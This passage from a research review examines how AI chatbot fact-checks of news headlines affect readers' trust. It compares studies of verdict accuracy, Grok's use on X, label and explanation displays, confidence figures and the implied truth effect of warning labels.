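Wrong verdicts on true headlines lowered trust in them about as much as correct verdicts raised it. The reasons and sources in the chatbot's answers evidently did little to help people recognise these mistakes. Based on the first study's averages, and ignoring "unverifiable" verdicts, a chatbot would have to be right about at least 51% of true headlines to avoid lowering trust in them overall. Wrong verdicts on false headlines had less effect, raising trust by only a third to three fifths as much as correct verdicts lowered it.

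The verdict "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines in both studies by He and colleagues, whereas belief rose after ChatGPT's unsure answers in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment. The wording may explain the difference, since "unverifiable" sounds more like a warning than "it is possible". For true headlines, the results of the two studies by He and colleagues conflicted on whether the verdict lowered trust. "Unverifiable" verdicts were uncommon, so these averages are less certain than those for correct verdicts.

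The experiment had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change could come from rating the same headline again, or from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to see. Rating the headlines again can't explain all of the change, because trust in true headlines rose after one verdict and fell after the opposite one. Participants who tried to give the expected answer could still have made both changes larger.

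The chatbot may also be less accurate on new rumours that haven't been fact-checked, because all the false headlines came from fact-checking organisations and it could look for their published verdicts.

### Was accuracy the obstacle?

He and colleagues give three reasons why their results differ from the earlier ones. In the earlier work, ChatGPT had no web search or special instructions for fact-checking, the headlines varied more in age, and participants saw screenshots instead of talking to a live chatbot. The studies also differ in other ways.

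| | DeVerna and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3.5, no web search | GPT-5.1 with web search |
| False headlines called false | 90% | 85–91% |
| True headlines called true | 15% | 80–91% |
| Form of the answer | Free text, often hedged | Verdict first, then reasons and sources |
| Contact with the chatbot | Screenshot | Live conversation |
| Political slant | None added | Left-leaning or right-leaning |
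| What participants knew | ChatGPT wrote the answers | Which news outlets the chatbot used |
| Headlines per person | 40, of varying age | 8, from the past six months |
| Question | Do you believe it, or would you share it? Yes or no | How much do you trust it? 1 to 5 |
| Comparison | Separate groups | Same people before and after |
| Recruitment | Qualtrics | Prolific |

After a correct verdict on a false headline, participants in He and colleagues' study trusted the headline less, but those in DeVerna and colleagues' study went on believing it. Better recall can't explain this difference, because the two chatbots were about equally good at catching false headlines. The five-point scale may explain part of it, because a person can lose some trust in a headline without changing a yes-or-no answer.

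The newer chatbot's large advantage was on true headlines. If He and colleagues' participants had received ChatGPT's 2023 mix of verdicts and reacted to each kind of verdict as they did in the experiment, the gap in trust between true and false headlines would have grown by about 0.3 points in the first study and 0.9 points in the second. With the newer chatbot's actual accuracy, and counting every verdict that wasn't correct as wrong, the gap grew by roughly 1.3 and 1.5 points. By this estimate, the benefit with ChatGPT's verdicts would have been more than three quarters smaller in the first study and about 40% smaller in the second.

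Conversely, if DeVerna and colleagues' participants had received verdicts as accurate as the newer chatbot's but had reacted to each kind of verdict as they did to ChatGPT's, their discernment would hardly have changed. Belief in true headlines would have risen by 2 or 3 points, and belief in false ones by about as much. This estimate is rough because it relies on only three headlines that ChatGPT confirmed.

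Accuracy on true headlines therefore seems to matter a great deal, but only if people act on the verdicts. Low accuracy could still be the main obstacle if it also makes people less likely to act on them. DeVerna and colleagues' participants saw ChatGPT give uncertain answers about 15 of 40 headlines, and they may have discounted its other answers as a result. This is plausible, but neither study tested it. An experiment could test it by showing people the same false headlines with the same correct verdicts and varying only how often the chatbot confirmed the true ones.

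### Asking Grok

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that fact-check requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with Grok and Perplexity, and were mostly about politics, economics and current events. According to the publication Indicator, "is this true" was the most common message to Grok in the six months after it joined X.

The 1.67 million requests show demand, but not how many people the answers influence. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges with Grok. According to Wack and Warren, one finding was that the answers often reach only small audiences. The person who asked may be the main reader.

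Grok responds to far more of the posts that users ask about than X's Community Notes do, and much sooner. In Wack and Warren's data, only 3.3% of those posts displayed a community note when the data was collected. Half of Grok's replies arrived within 59 seconds, while the typical note took more than seven hours to appear.

Renault and colleagues compared the Grok and Perplexity bots with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers on 54.5% of ratings and Perplexity on 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other on 64.0%. Versions of Grok that developers can access outside X agreed with the fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other, so the bot on X may have been less accurate than its underlying model could be.

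These percentages are lower than the 80 to 91% in He and colleagues' experiment, but they measure something different. He and colleagues chose headlines with a clear answer, whereas users of X ask about all kinds of posts, including exaggerated or partly true ones. If professional fact-checkers agree with each other on fewer than two thirds of such posts, even an excellent detector will often disagree with one of the fact-checkers.

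Many of the disagreements are also mild. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both rated. In only 13.6% of cases did one rate the post true and the other false, and they differed less sharply on the remaining third.

A later version of the study, which Wack and Warren cite, finds a smaller gap between Grok-3 and professional fact-checkers. Across 188 posts, Grok-3's agreement with a fact-checker was 57.9%, compared with 59.3% between fact-checkers. This version also lowers the number of requests to about 1.56 million. The bots did less well when compared with Community Notes. Glauser reports that, in the first version, they rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that Community Notes had judged misleading.

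In Wack and Warren's data, Grok also gave a mixed answer on 20% of the posts for which they recovered a reply. A second AI system checked a sample of the posts with mixed answers and rated 100 of the 167 it could settle as accurate. Readers who take a mixed answer as a warning will therefore doubt accurate posts more often than inaccurate ones. ChatGPT's unsure answers about headlines showed the same pattern.

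Readers also get little help checking Grok's answers. In Wack and Warren's data, only 30% of its replies named a source or included a link, 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no support. Nearly all the first replies from He and colleagues' chatbot contained a citation, but people still followed many of its mistakes.

The bots tend to fail worst during breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts and found that Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory answers in the first days of the war. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes similar problems in the 2026 Middle East conflict. Grok sometimes failed to recognise manipulated material, but at other times it answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers.

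Web search can't solve this problem completely, because reliable reports may not exist yet when people start asking. Chatbots other than Grok also make mistakes, and on topics other than wars. For its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), NewsGuard tested 11 leading chatbots in January 2026 on ten false claims that were spreading online. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time.

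Despite these errors, fact-checks from such models seem to help on average. In a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that seeing the fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, with effects about as large as those in studies of professional fact-checking. This agrees with He and colleagues' result and suggests that the lack of benefit in 2023 isn't typical of newer systems.

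### Political reactions to the verdicts

In that survey experiment, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew Grok had written them. Renault and colleagues found no such difference for Perplexity. Users who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans, while those who ask Perplexity are more likely to be Democrats. Users from both parties more often ask about posts by Republicans, and both bots more often rate those posts as inaccurate.

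The political slant of the answers mattered little in He and colleagues' experiment. Most participants recognised which side their chatbot leaned towards, but their trust in headlines moved in the direction of its verdicts whichever side that was. The clearest exception in the first study was that trust in true headlines that didn't suit a participant's politics rose less when the participant also saw the chatbot as politically distant. He and colleagues found no similar pattern for false headlines.

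When people in the second study could choose the slant, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning version and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. The right-leaning version was slightly less accurate, so this choice could leave conservatives with somewhat worse verdicts, even if both groups responded to the verdicts in the same way.

The two studies' results may differ because Grok is a well-known product with a political reputation, whereas He and colleagues' chatbots were new to participants. If so, people react more to a name they already have opinions about than to an answer's slant. Neither experiment varied the name and the slant separately, so this is a guess.

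AI labels may work better than human ones at reducing some Republicans' engagement with false posts. In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (Hegemann, 2025), 1,450 Republicans saw invented posts that endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. Some posts carried a label from an AI, an independent fact-checker or Community Notes. Overall, labels lowered engagement with the false posts by 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%. AI labels lowered it more reliably than labels from independent fact-checkers, which had no dependable effect.

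The overall effect is small, and Hegemann measured engagement, which can differ from belief. The count included every reaction, repost and comment, even those from readers who objected to a false post. Attitudes may also be changing. Hegemann notes that a 2020 study found the opposite, that AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information.

A laboratory experiment at Luiss University in Rome suggests that AI verdicts don't remove political bias and may strengthen it. For *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*, Manghi paid 76 people to classify 30 short news items in three rounds of ten. Each round had seven true items and three false ones. People wrote the false items in the first round, and an AI wrote them in the other two. In the last round, participants also saw Grok's estimate of the probability that each item was true, but they were told only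 that it came from an AI.

Participants' accuracy was 82% in the first round, 84% in the second and 80% in the last, when they saw the AI's probability. These differences could be due to chance. Participants wrongly rejected 14% of true items in the first round, 12% in the second and about 18% in the last. They accepted about a quarter of the false items in each of the last two rounds. Seeing the probability may have made people more suspicious of true news without helping them catch false news, but the evidence for this is weak.

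Political bias was clearer. Manghi compared each participant's views with the political message of each item and found that people made more mistakes when a false item suited their views or a true one didn't. Compared with no political push towards the wrong answer, the strongest push on the study's scale raised the chance of an error by about 6 percentage points in the first round and 15 points in the last.

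The AI's probability may not have caused this increase. Everyone went through the rounds in the same order, and each round used different news items, so the last set may have provoked stronger political reactions. Manghi adjusted for the items' topic and political direction, but the sets may have differed in other ways. Participants also saw only a number, with no reasons, sources or information about the AI's accuracy. Their reactions may therefore be a poor guide to how people respond to a chatbot that explains its verdict.

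## Labels, confidence and explanations

A platform can also help readers without changing the detector, by changing how it displays each verdict. It can show a bare label, add a confidence figure, explain the verdict or put the evidence beside it. A good display raises R, the uptake of correct advice, or lowers W, the uptake of wrong advice. By the advice-taking formula, for a reader with unaided accuracy h and a detector with accuracy a,

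change in assisted accuracy = (1 − h)·a·(change in R) − h·(1 − a)·(change in W)

If the reader is right 65% of the time and the detector 75%, each extra point of R raises the reader's accuracy by 0.26 points, and each extra point of W lowers it by 0.16. A display that only makes verdicts more persuasive, raising R and W equally, lowers accuracy if the detector is less accurate than the reader. An experiment can't measure that loss if every verdict in it is correct.

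### Stating a verdict or leaving it open

Some designers prefer detectors that don't volunteer a verdict. They hope that people who have to weigh the information themselves will think harder and follow fewer of the detector's mistakes, which would lower W. But this could also lower R.

In *Keep talking and nobody decides*, Mortaga, Sieger and colleagues tested this at the University of Lübeck in 2024 with 99 people, mostly young. Each person judged five social media posts with one version of a chatbot and five with another. One version opened with a hedged verdict, for example that the post "probably" contained misinformation. The other opened by saying that there were many opinions about the post and offering to help. Both ran on GPT-3.5 and answered participants' questions.

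Participants were right 82% of the time with the opening verdict and 76% without it, a difference of about one correct judgement in every 17 posts. They engaged slightly more without the verdict, writing 1.29 messages per post instead of 1.14. They trusted the two versions about equally.

The version without a verdict showed evidence only when participants asked for it, and many hardly asked anything. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether evidence alone works better than a verdict. Mortaga and colleagues also report no deliberately wrong verdicts, so the six-point gain mostly reflects participants following correct advice. With a less reliable detector, the gain could shrink or disappear.

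### Warnings with a graph

Readers have little reason to believe a label that names a machine-learning system as its source unless they can see what the system found. *Trust It or Not* (Seo, Xiong and Lee, 2019) compared several such labels in two experiments with 1,176 Americans. Participants saw eight political headlines, half of them false, and rated each one's accuracy on a five-point scale with "unsure" in the middle. The warnings appeared on all the false headlines and none of the true ones.

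One label read "Disputed by a Machine Learning Algorithm". A second version added "with 97% Accuracy", and a third added a bar chart with scores for the reliability of the source, the truthfulness of the text and the truthfulness of the picture. A fourth label named the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact instead. The team made up the accuracy figure and the scores, and no algorithm was involved.

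| Warning | False headlines judged inaccurate | True headlines judged accurate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Publisher visible* | | | |
| None | 72.6% | 39.7% | 1.17 |
| Fact-checkers | 79.2% | 45.1% | 1.37 |
| Algorithm | 71.7% | 38.4% | 1.12 |
| Algorithm, 97% accuracy | 74.5% | 39.7% | 1.34 |
| *Publisher hidden* | | | |
| None | 70.1% | 44.8% | 1.20 |
| Fact-checkers | 73.9% | 42.5% | 1.33 |
| Algorithm | 73.8% | 39.8% | 1.26 |
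| Algorithm with graph | 78.3% | 43.0% | 1.41* |

*The only d′ that differs significantly from the group without warnings.

The graph helped people recognise false headlines without making them doubt true ones more, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference in d′ only just reached significance (p = 0.048), and it was one of six such comparisons. Much of the change came from participants answering "inaccurate" instead of "unsure". Without warnings, they believed about 9% of the false headlines, so there was little false belief to correct. With the graph, they believed 4%.

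Even so, only 12% of those who saw the graph said they trusted the warning a lot or a great deal, compared with 31% for the fact-checkers' label and 8% for the plain algorithm label. Participants may have used the scores to form their own judgement without relying on the algorithm's. A platform that chose the label users said they trusted most would have rejected the graph.

People would have judged every headline correctly if they had taken the ones with warnings as false and the rest as true. Their accuracy was far below that with every label. Seo and colleagues never put a warning on a true headline, so their results can't show whether a convincing graph would make a false alarm more harmful.

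### What a confidence figure means

A confidence figure should help readers choose which verdicts to follow. If they accept the confident ones and check the doubtful ones, R rises and W falls. This works only if the confident verdicts are right more often than the doubtful ones.

A detector is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it gives each of 100 posts an 80% chance of being false. That figure is calibrated if about 80 of the posts are false, and overconfident if only 60 are. Calibration is different from accuracy. In a feed where 2% of posts are false, a detector that gave every post a 2% chance of being false would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help anyone tell which posts were false.

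Confidence figures calibrated on a test collection become inaccurate when the share of false posts changes. Suppose half of the posts in the test were false, and the detector gives a new post a 90% chance of being false. In a feed where only 2% of posts are false, the real chance is about 16%, because false posts are much rarer there than in the test. A platform that displayed "90%" would overstate the risk more than fivefold. To avoid this, it can have fact-checkers examine a sample of posts at each confidence level and display the share they find to be false.

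Experiments on confidence displays give mixed results. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, in which confidence scores brought people's trust into line with the AI's reliability but didn't make their decisions more accurate. People still couldn't tell which verdicts with the same confidence score were wrong. Verbal hedges look more promising. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance on a language model. Wording matters, though, since belief in false headlines rose after some of ChatGPT's "unsure" answers in the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues.

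Warren and colleagues ran their own experiment on claims from fact-checking sites. Each of 208 participants saw eight claims, with a language model's verdict and a certainty percentage for each. They could also open two documents containing the model's evidence. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

Participants used 63% of the verdicts with a certainty above 50% and 47% of the rest, even though the team had balanced the claims so that certain verdicts were right no more often than uncertain ones.

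The certainty score was also easy to misread. The team had calculated it from entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible verdicts, and most readers couldn't be expected to know that. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without producing as much energy as was used to build it. The model labeled the claim "False" with 31% certainty. A reader who took 31% as the chance that the verdict was right would conclude that the claim was probably true.

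Even an informative figure might not help much if people respond to it this weakly. Suppose half of a detector's verdicts are confident and right 90% of the time, while the other half are doubtful and right 60% of the time. If readers accepted 63% of the confident verdicts and 47% of the doubtful ones, 77% of the verdicts they accepted would be right, compared with 75% if they ignored the figure and accepted both kinds equally often.

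### Explaining the doubt instead of the verdict

A sentence about why the model is unsure might work better than a percentage, because it shows the reader where the verdict is weak. Warren and colleagues compared three groups of about 70 people each. All three saw the model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. One group saw nothing more. Another also read an explanation of the verdict, for example that the windmill claim came from a misrepresented quotation. The third also read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which listed the passages of evidence that had raised or lowered its certainty.

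| Explanation of | Correct verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict | 76% | 39% | 37 points |
| The uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 39 points |
| Nothing | 73% | 36% | 37 points |

The groups didn't differ significantly. If there was any effect, people who read explanations of the model's uncertainty were a little more cautious with every verdict, whether it was right or wrong. Some found the explanations confusing, perhaps because one item on a list could raise the model's certainty and the next two lower it.

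All three groups could read the evidence, so the explanations may have added little. Because every group also saw a certainty figure, the experiment doesn't show whether readers would be better off without one. It also doesn't measure accuracy directly, since people who chose more research hadn't yet decided whether the claim was true.

### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can sound reasonable without reflecting how the model reached its verdict. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which includes the experiment by Warren and colleagues, calls these two properties plausibility and faithfulness, and treats usefulness to people as a third. Language models are very good at writing plausible explanations. Readers can use an explanation to catch a mistake only if the text shows some sign of it.

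Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave 80 crowdworkers 20 claims each, half of them false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. The workers were split equally among five displays. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, judged 78% of the claims correctly.

| Display | Workers' accuracy, ChatGPT right | Workers' accuracy, ChatGPT wrong |
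|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, workers reached 74% accuracy with ChatGPT's explanations, 73% with the passages and 59% with the claim alone. They spent about one minute on each claim with an explanation and two and a half minutes with the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, workers were much less accurate with its explanation than with the claim alone.

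These figures imply an R of about 67% and a W of about 29%, if nobody abandoned a correct answer that ChatGPT agreed with. Both are higher than the 34% and 20% that Berger and colleagues found across ten datasets. At these rates, workers' accuracy would rise by about 0.44 points for each point the AI's accuracy rises, instead of 0.25. With explanations, people may therefore gain more when a detector improves and lose more when it gets worse. The groups had only 16 workers each, so the estimates are rough.

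People were 8 points more accurate with the explanation than with the passages on claims that ChatGPT got right, but 19 points less accurate on claims it got wrong. If these differences held for other systems, explanations would help people more than passages only when the AI was right more than about 70% of the time. Current models with web search exceed that on headlines that fact-checkers have already covered, but may not during breaking news.

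Workers who resisted a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT labelled as false a claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave places of death and burial that matched the claim. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which is good for accuracy but gives readers fewer ways to spot the remaining mistakes.

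Si and colleagues had no group that saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the verdict from that of the explanation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) did separate them in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Their 308 participants answered difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The team prepared a right and a wrong answer to each question from an invented AI. Participants saw an answer alone, with an explanation, with three source links or with both.

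The first two columns below give the share of participants who agreed with the AI. The other columns apply those rates to AIs of different accuracy.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed, AI right | Agreed, AI wrong | People's accuracy, AI at 50% | AI at 75% | AI at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 55.9% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 63.0% | 72.1% |
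| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 63.0% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 65.7% | 74.2% |

Explanations raised people's agreement with the AI's right answers by 11 points and with its wrong answers by about 5. Links raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10. If the AI were right 90% of the time, explanations would still help people more than links, because there would be few wrong answers to catch.

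Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong without help, and the wrong answer to these often seemed more likely. News readers usually know more about the subject, so they should agree with wrong answers less often.

Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the answer to the question about Brazil was yes, but the populations given were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves than when they were consistent.

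### Explanations of news stories

Explanations helped non-experts in an experiment that used real news. For *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) asked 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists to rate eight news items before and after seeing a simulated AI's truthfulness score. One group saw only the score. A second group also saw the article's reading difficulty and coloured highlights on emotional language and on statements relevant to the article's truthfulness. A third group saw the score and a short written explanation.

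Crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82% after they saw the AI's rating. The AI was right on six of the eight items (75%), so crowdworkers and the AI together did better than either alone. Journalists were right 88% of the time alone and 89% with the AI. Crowdworkers came closest to them with written explanations and stayed clearly behind with highlights. The gap with written explanations was not significant, but each version had only 8 to 10 journalists, so this is weak evidence that crowdworkers had caught up.

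The explanations were also better than a real detector could be relied on to produce, because people wrote them, partly from the summaries on fact-checking sites. Schmitt and colleagues put the AI's two mistakes on items that were clearly true or clearly false, so that participants had a good chance of noticing them. Both groups agreed with the AI less on these two items, though the drop was smaller among crowdworkers than among journalists. A real detector will tend to make its mistakes on harder stories.

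People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it helps. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the AI had justified its answer. Explanations without links scored 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. In the study by Schmitt and colleagues, highlights and written explanations raised crowdworkers' trust in the AI by similar amounts, but the written explanations improved the workers' accuracy more.

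### Evidence beside the verdict

Passages from a source let readers check the verdict. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared such passages with a language model's explanations in a task close to fact-checking. The 162 participants checked answers that an AI had extracted from three science articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. For each answer, one group could open the full article, another could open the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third could open a model's explanation.

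| Help | Seconds per answer | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| Model's explanation | 25 | 80.8% | 86.5% |

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the share of the AI's errors they caught differed widely. Because exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, these averages imply that participants rejected about 81% of the wrong answers when they had the paragraphs, 74% with the full article and only 41% with the explanation. The explanation group made up for this by accepting 98% of the right answers, compared with 84% in the group with paragraphs. Its overall accuracy would have fallen much further behind if more of the AI's answers had been wrong.

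This was a harsh test of explanations because Irons and colleagues had instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, while participants believed that a second AI was checking whether each answer was correct. A model with neutral instructions would probably have exposed more of the errors. But a chatbot that defends its own verdict behaves much like the model in this experiment.

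Adding the passages to an explanation doesn't necessarily undo the explanation's effect. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, workers who had both were right on 43% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, compared with 54% for those who had only the passages. This difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the combination gave people the benefits of both. Workers who had both also took the most time, 2.7 minutes per claim.

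Readers must also look at the evidence for it to help. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants clicked on a source for only about a quarter of the answers that had links. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, where the evidence opened on the same page and judging the AI was the whole task, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Of the participants who got no written explanation, 83% opened everything, compared with 55 to 57% of those who got one. An explanation seems to replace some of the reading that would help people check it.

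The mere presence of sources makes an answer look more credible, which may help some people who never click the links, but only if good answers have better sources than bad ones. The links that Kim and colleagues used were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a reader who followed them could often discover that the AI was wrong. Citations protected readers much less from the mistakes of the news chatbot in He and colleagues' study. A chatbot may misjudge a story because its sources are misleading, and then the links lead the reader to the same error.

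Evidence can also be missing, as it often is during breaking news. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the ten Wikipedia passages contained everything needed to check 81.5% of the claims. When something was missing, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80% to 68%, and people given the passages were also less accurate.

When people can't see where evidence comes from, they look for other signs that it is reliable. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated the presence of statistics as a sign of reliability. A platform that displays extracts without naming their sources could therefore make an invented number more convincing.

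### Arguments for and against

A system can also present the best case for each side and leave the decision to the reader. This should reduce W, because readers also see the case against a wrong verdict. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, two-sided explanations raised workers' accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims that ChatGPT had misjudged, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims it had judged correctly. Because ChatGPT was right on 78% of claims, the losses outweighed the gains. Two-sided explanations did no better than the Wikipedia passages on either kind of claim.

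A language model can argue well for something false. One claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins, when he actually ranks fifth. Asked to support the claim, ChatGPT repeated that Torre was third and attributed this to Wikipedia, which misled some workers. In other cases, it couldn't find an argument for the wrong side and gave the same answer for both sides, which was a useful clue.

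Palod and colleagues tested a version of two-sided explanations that kept the AI's answer visible. They gave 125 high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, too hard for most of them to solve. Participants earned a bonus for correctly judging whether the AI's answer was right, and half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before its final answer.

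| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |

People were least likely to accept wrong answers when they saw two-sided explanations. Palod and colleagues conclude that only this format improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the other explanations persuaded without informing, but this contrast is sharper than their figures support. People who saw the full reasoning trace told right answers from wrong ones just as well, and every kind of explanation did better than none. False trust, which the study defines as the share of accepted answers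 that were wrong, was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47%. It was 44% for those who saw an argument for the answer and 41% for those who saw arguments on both sides.

Each group had 25 people who each judged four wrong answers, so a difference of 7 points in the acceptance of wrong answers is about seven judgements and could easily be due to chance. Participants' ratings again did not match their performance. They rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other format.

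Using two-sided explanations for news would also mean producing new arguments for misinformation, because most false stories have no respectable case in their favour and the platform would have to commission one. The format makes more sense for claims on which the evidence is divided.

### Choosing a display

The best display depends on how accurate the detector is and how much time the reader will spend. Someone scrolling through a feed won't read ten passages for each post, whereas someone who has asked a chatbot about a post may want to see the evidence. These choices have some support:

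| Display choice | Evidence | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Open with a verdict instead of waiting for questions | Mortaga and colleagues | Social media posts |
| Add specific reasons to an algorithm's warning | Seo and colleagues | Political headlines |
| Write the explanation from a proper fact-check | Schmitt and colleagues | News items |
| Let readers open the evidence without leaving the page | Warren and colleagues | Claims from fact-checking sites |
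| Link to accurate sources | Kim and colleagues | Difficult trivia |
| Prefer passages to explanations when the AI is often wrong | Si and colleagues; Irons and colleagues | Wikipedia claims; science articles |

The first three have been tested on news or similar material, but mostly with verdicts that were correct or mistakes that were easy to spot. People used evidence shown on the same page, but every group in that experiment had it, so the experiment doesn't show whether it helped. The results for links, and for passages compared with explanations, come from topics on which people have few political loyalties and reliable sources already exist. A new political story may not meet either condition.

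These experiments also don't show whether adding a calibrated confidence figure to a news verdict helps, or whether two-sided explanations help with contested news. A useful test would give people the same recent stories and the same mix of right and wrong verdicts, and vary only the display. It would need to include enough wrong verdicts to measure W and let participants scroll past the evidence, as they can at home.

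## Effects on unlabelled stories and on other readers

Experiments on labels usually measure how one person judges one labelled story. On a platform, people also see unlabelled stories and read comments by others who saw the same label. A label can therefore change what people believe about other stories, and one reader's reaction to it can influence other readers.

### Stories without a label

A warning on one headline can make the unlabelled headlines around it seem more reliable. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Implied Truth Effect* why sensible readers would react this way. If fact-checkers label the false stories they find, a story without a label may have passed a check.

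Suppose a reader thinks each of 100 headlines is as likely to be true as false, and believes fact-checkers examine half of them and never make mistakes. The reader then expects 25 of the 50 false headlines to carry a warning. Of the 75 without one, 50 are true, so belief in an unlabelled headline should rise from 50% to 67%. If the reader thinks fact-checkers examine one headline in ten, that belief should rise only to 53%.

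Pennycook and colleagues tested this in 2017 with 5,271 American online workers, who rated the accuracy of 24 political headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" under six of the twelve false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the rating of a false headline by about 0.03. In the group that saw warnings, ratings of the headlines without one rose by about 0.01, whether the headlines were true or false.

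In 2019 the team asked 1,568 people which of 32 headlines they would consider sharing, and used a much more visible red stamp. One group saw "FALSE" on three quarters of the false headlines. Another group also saw "TRUE" on three quarters of the true ones.

| Headline | No labels | "FALSE" labels only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, labelled | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unlabelled | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
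| True, labelled | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unlabelled | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

With "FALSE" labels only, people were 6 points more willing to share the false headlines that had no label. Adding "TRUE" labels slightly reversed this effect, because people could see that nobody had checked the unlabelled headlines. The share of participants who thought that unlabelled headlines had passed a check fell from 38% to 16%. Explaining the policy wasn't enough, since the instructions had already said that unchecked headlines would carry no label.

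The labels still helped overall. Across all the headlines, people were more willing to share true ones than false ones by 11 points without labels, 23 with "FALSE" labels and 26 with both "FALSE" and "TRUE" labels. But the "FALSE" labels covered three quarters of the false ones. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that warnings would increase average belief in false news and its spread if they covered fewer than a third of false headlines.

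That estimate leaves out true headlines, which also gain from the lack of a label. If warnings covered only 10% of false headlines and the effects on accuracy ratings stayed the same, the average rating would rise by 0.007 for false headlines and 0.011 for true ones, so discernment would still improve slightly. In the sharing results, unlabelled false headlines gained more than true ones. By those figures, sharing discernment would fall if warnings covered less than about 14% of false headlines.

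Detectors could reduce the problem because they can check every post immediately. Facebook took more than three days to label a story after fact-checkers disputed it, according to a leaked 2017 email that Pennycook and colleagues cite. In the meantime, readers saw the story without a label among others with warnings. But a detector with a high threshold would still leave many false stories unlabelled.

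The effect of a label about who made something can also depend on the content around it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with human-written Airbnb profiles. Describing a profile as AI-written lowered trust in it only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Other side effects of such labels seem limited. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that AI labels made texts seem less accurate but had no significant effect on people's concern about online misinformation.

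### How seldom anyone confirms a true story

Most correction systems rarely use the "TRUE" labels that solved the problem in Pennycook and colleagues' experiment. Wack and Warren analysed about 116,000 verdicts from 39 professional fact-checking organisations and found that only 8% rated a claim true. The share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or a no, was an exception, with about 74% of its verdicts "true".

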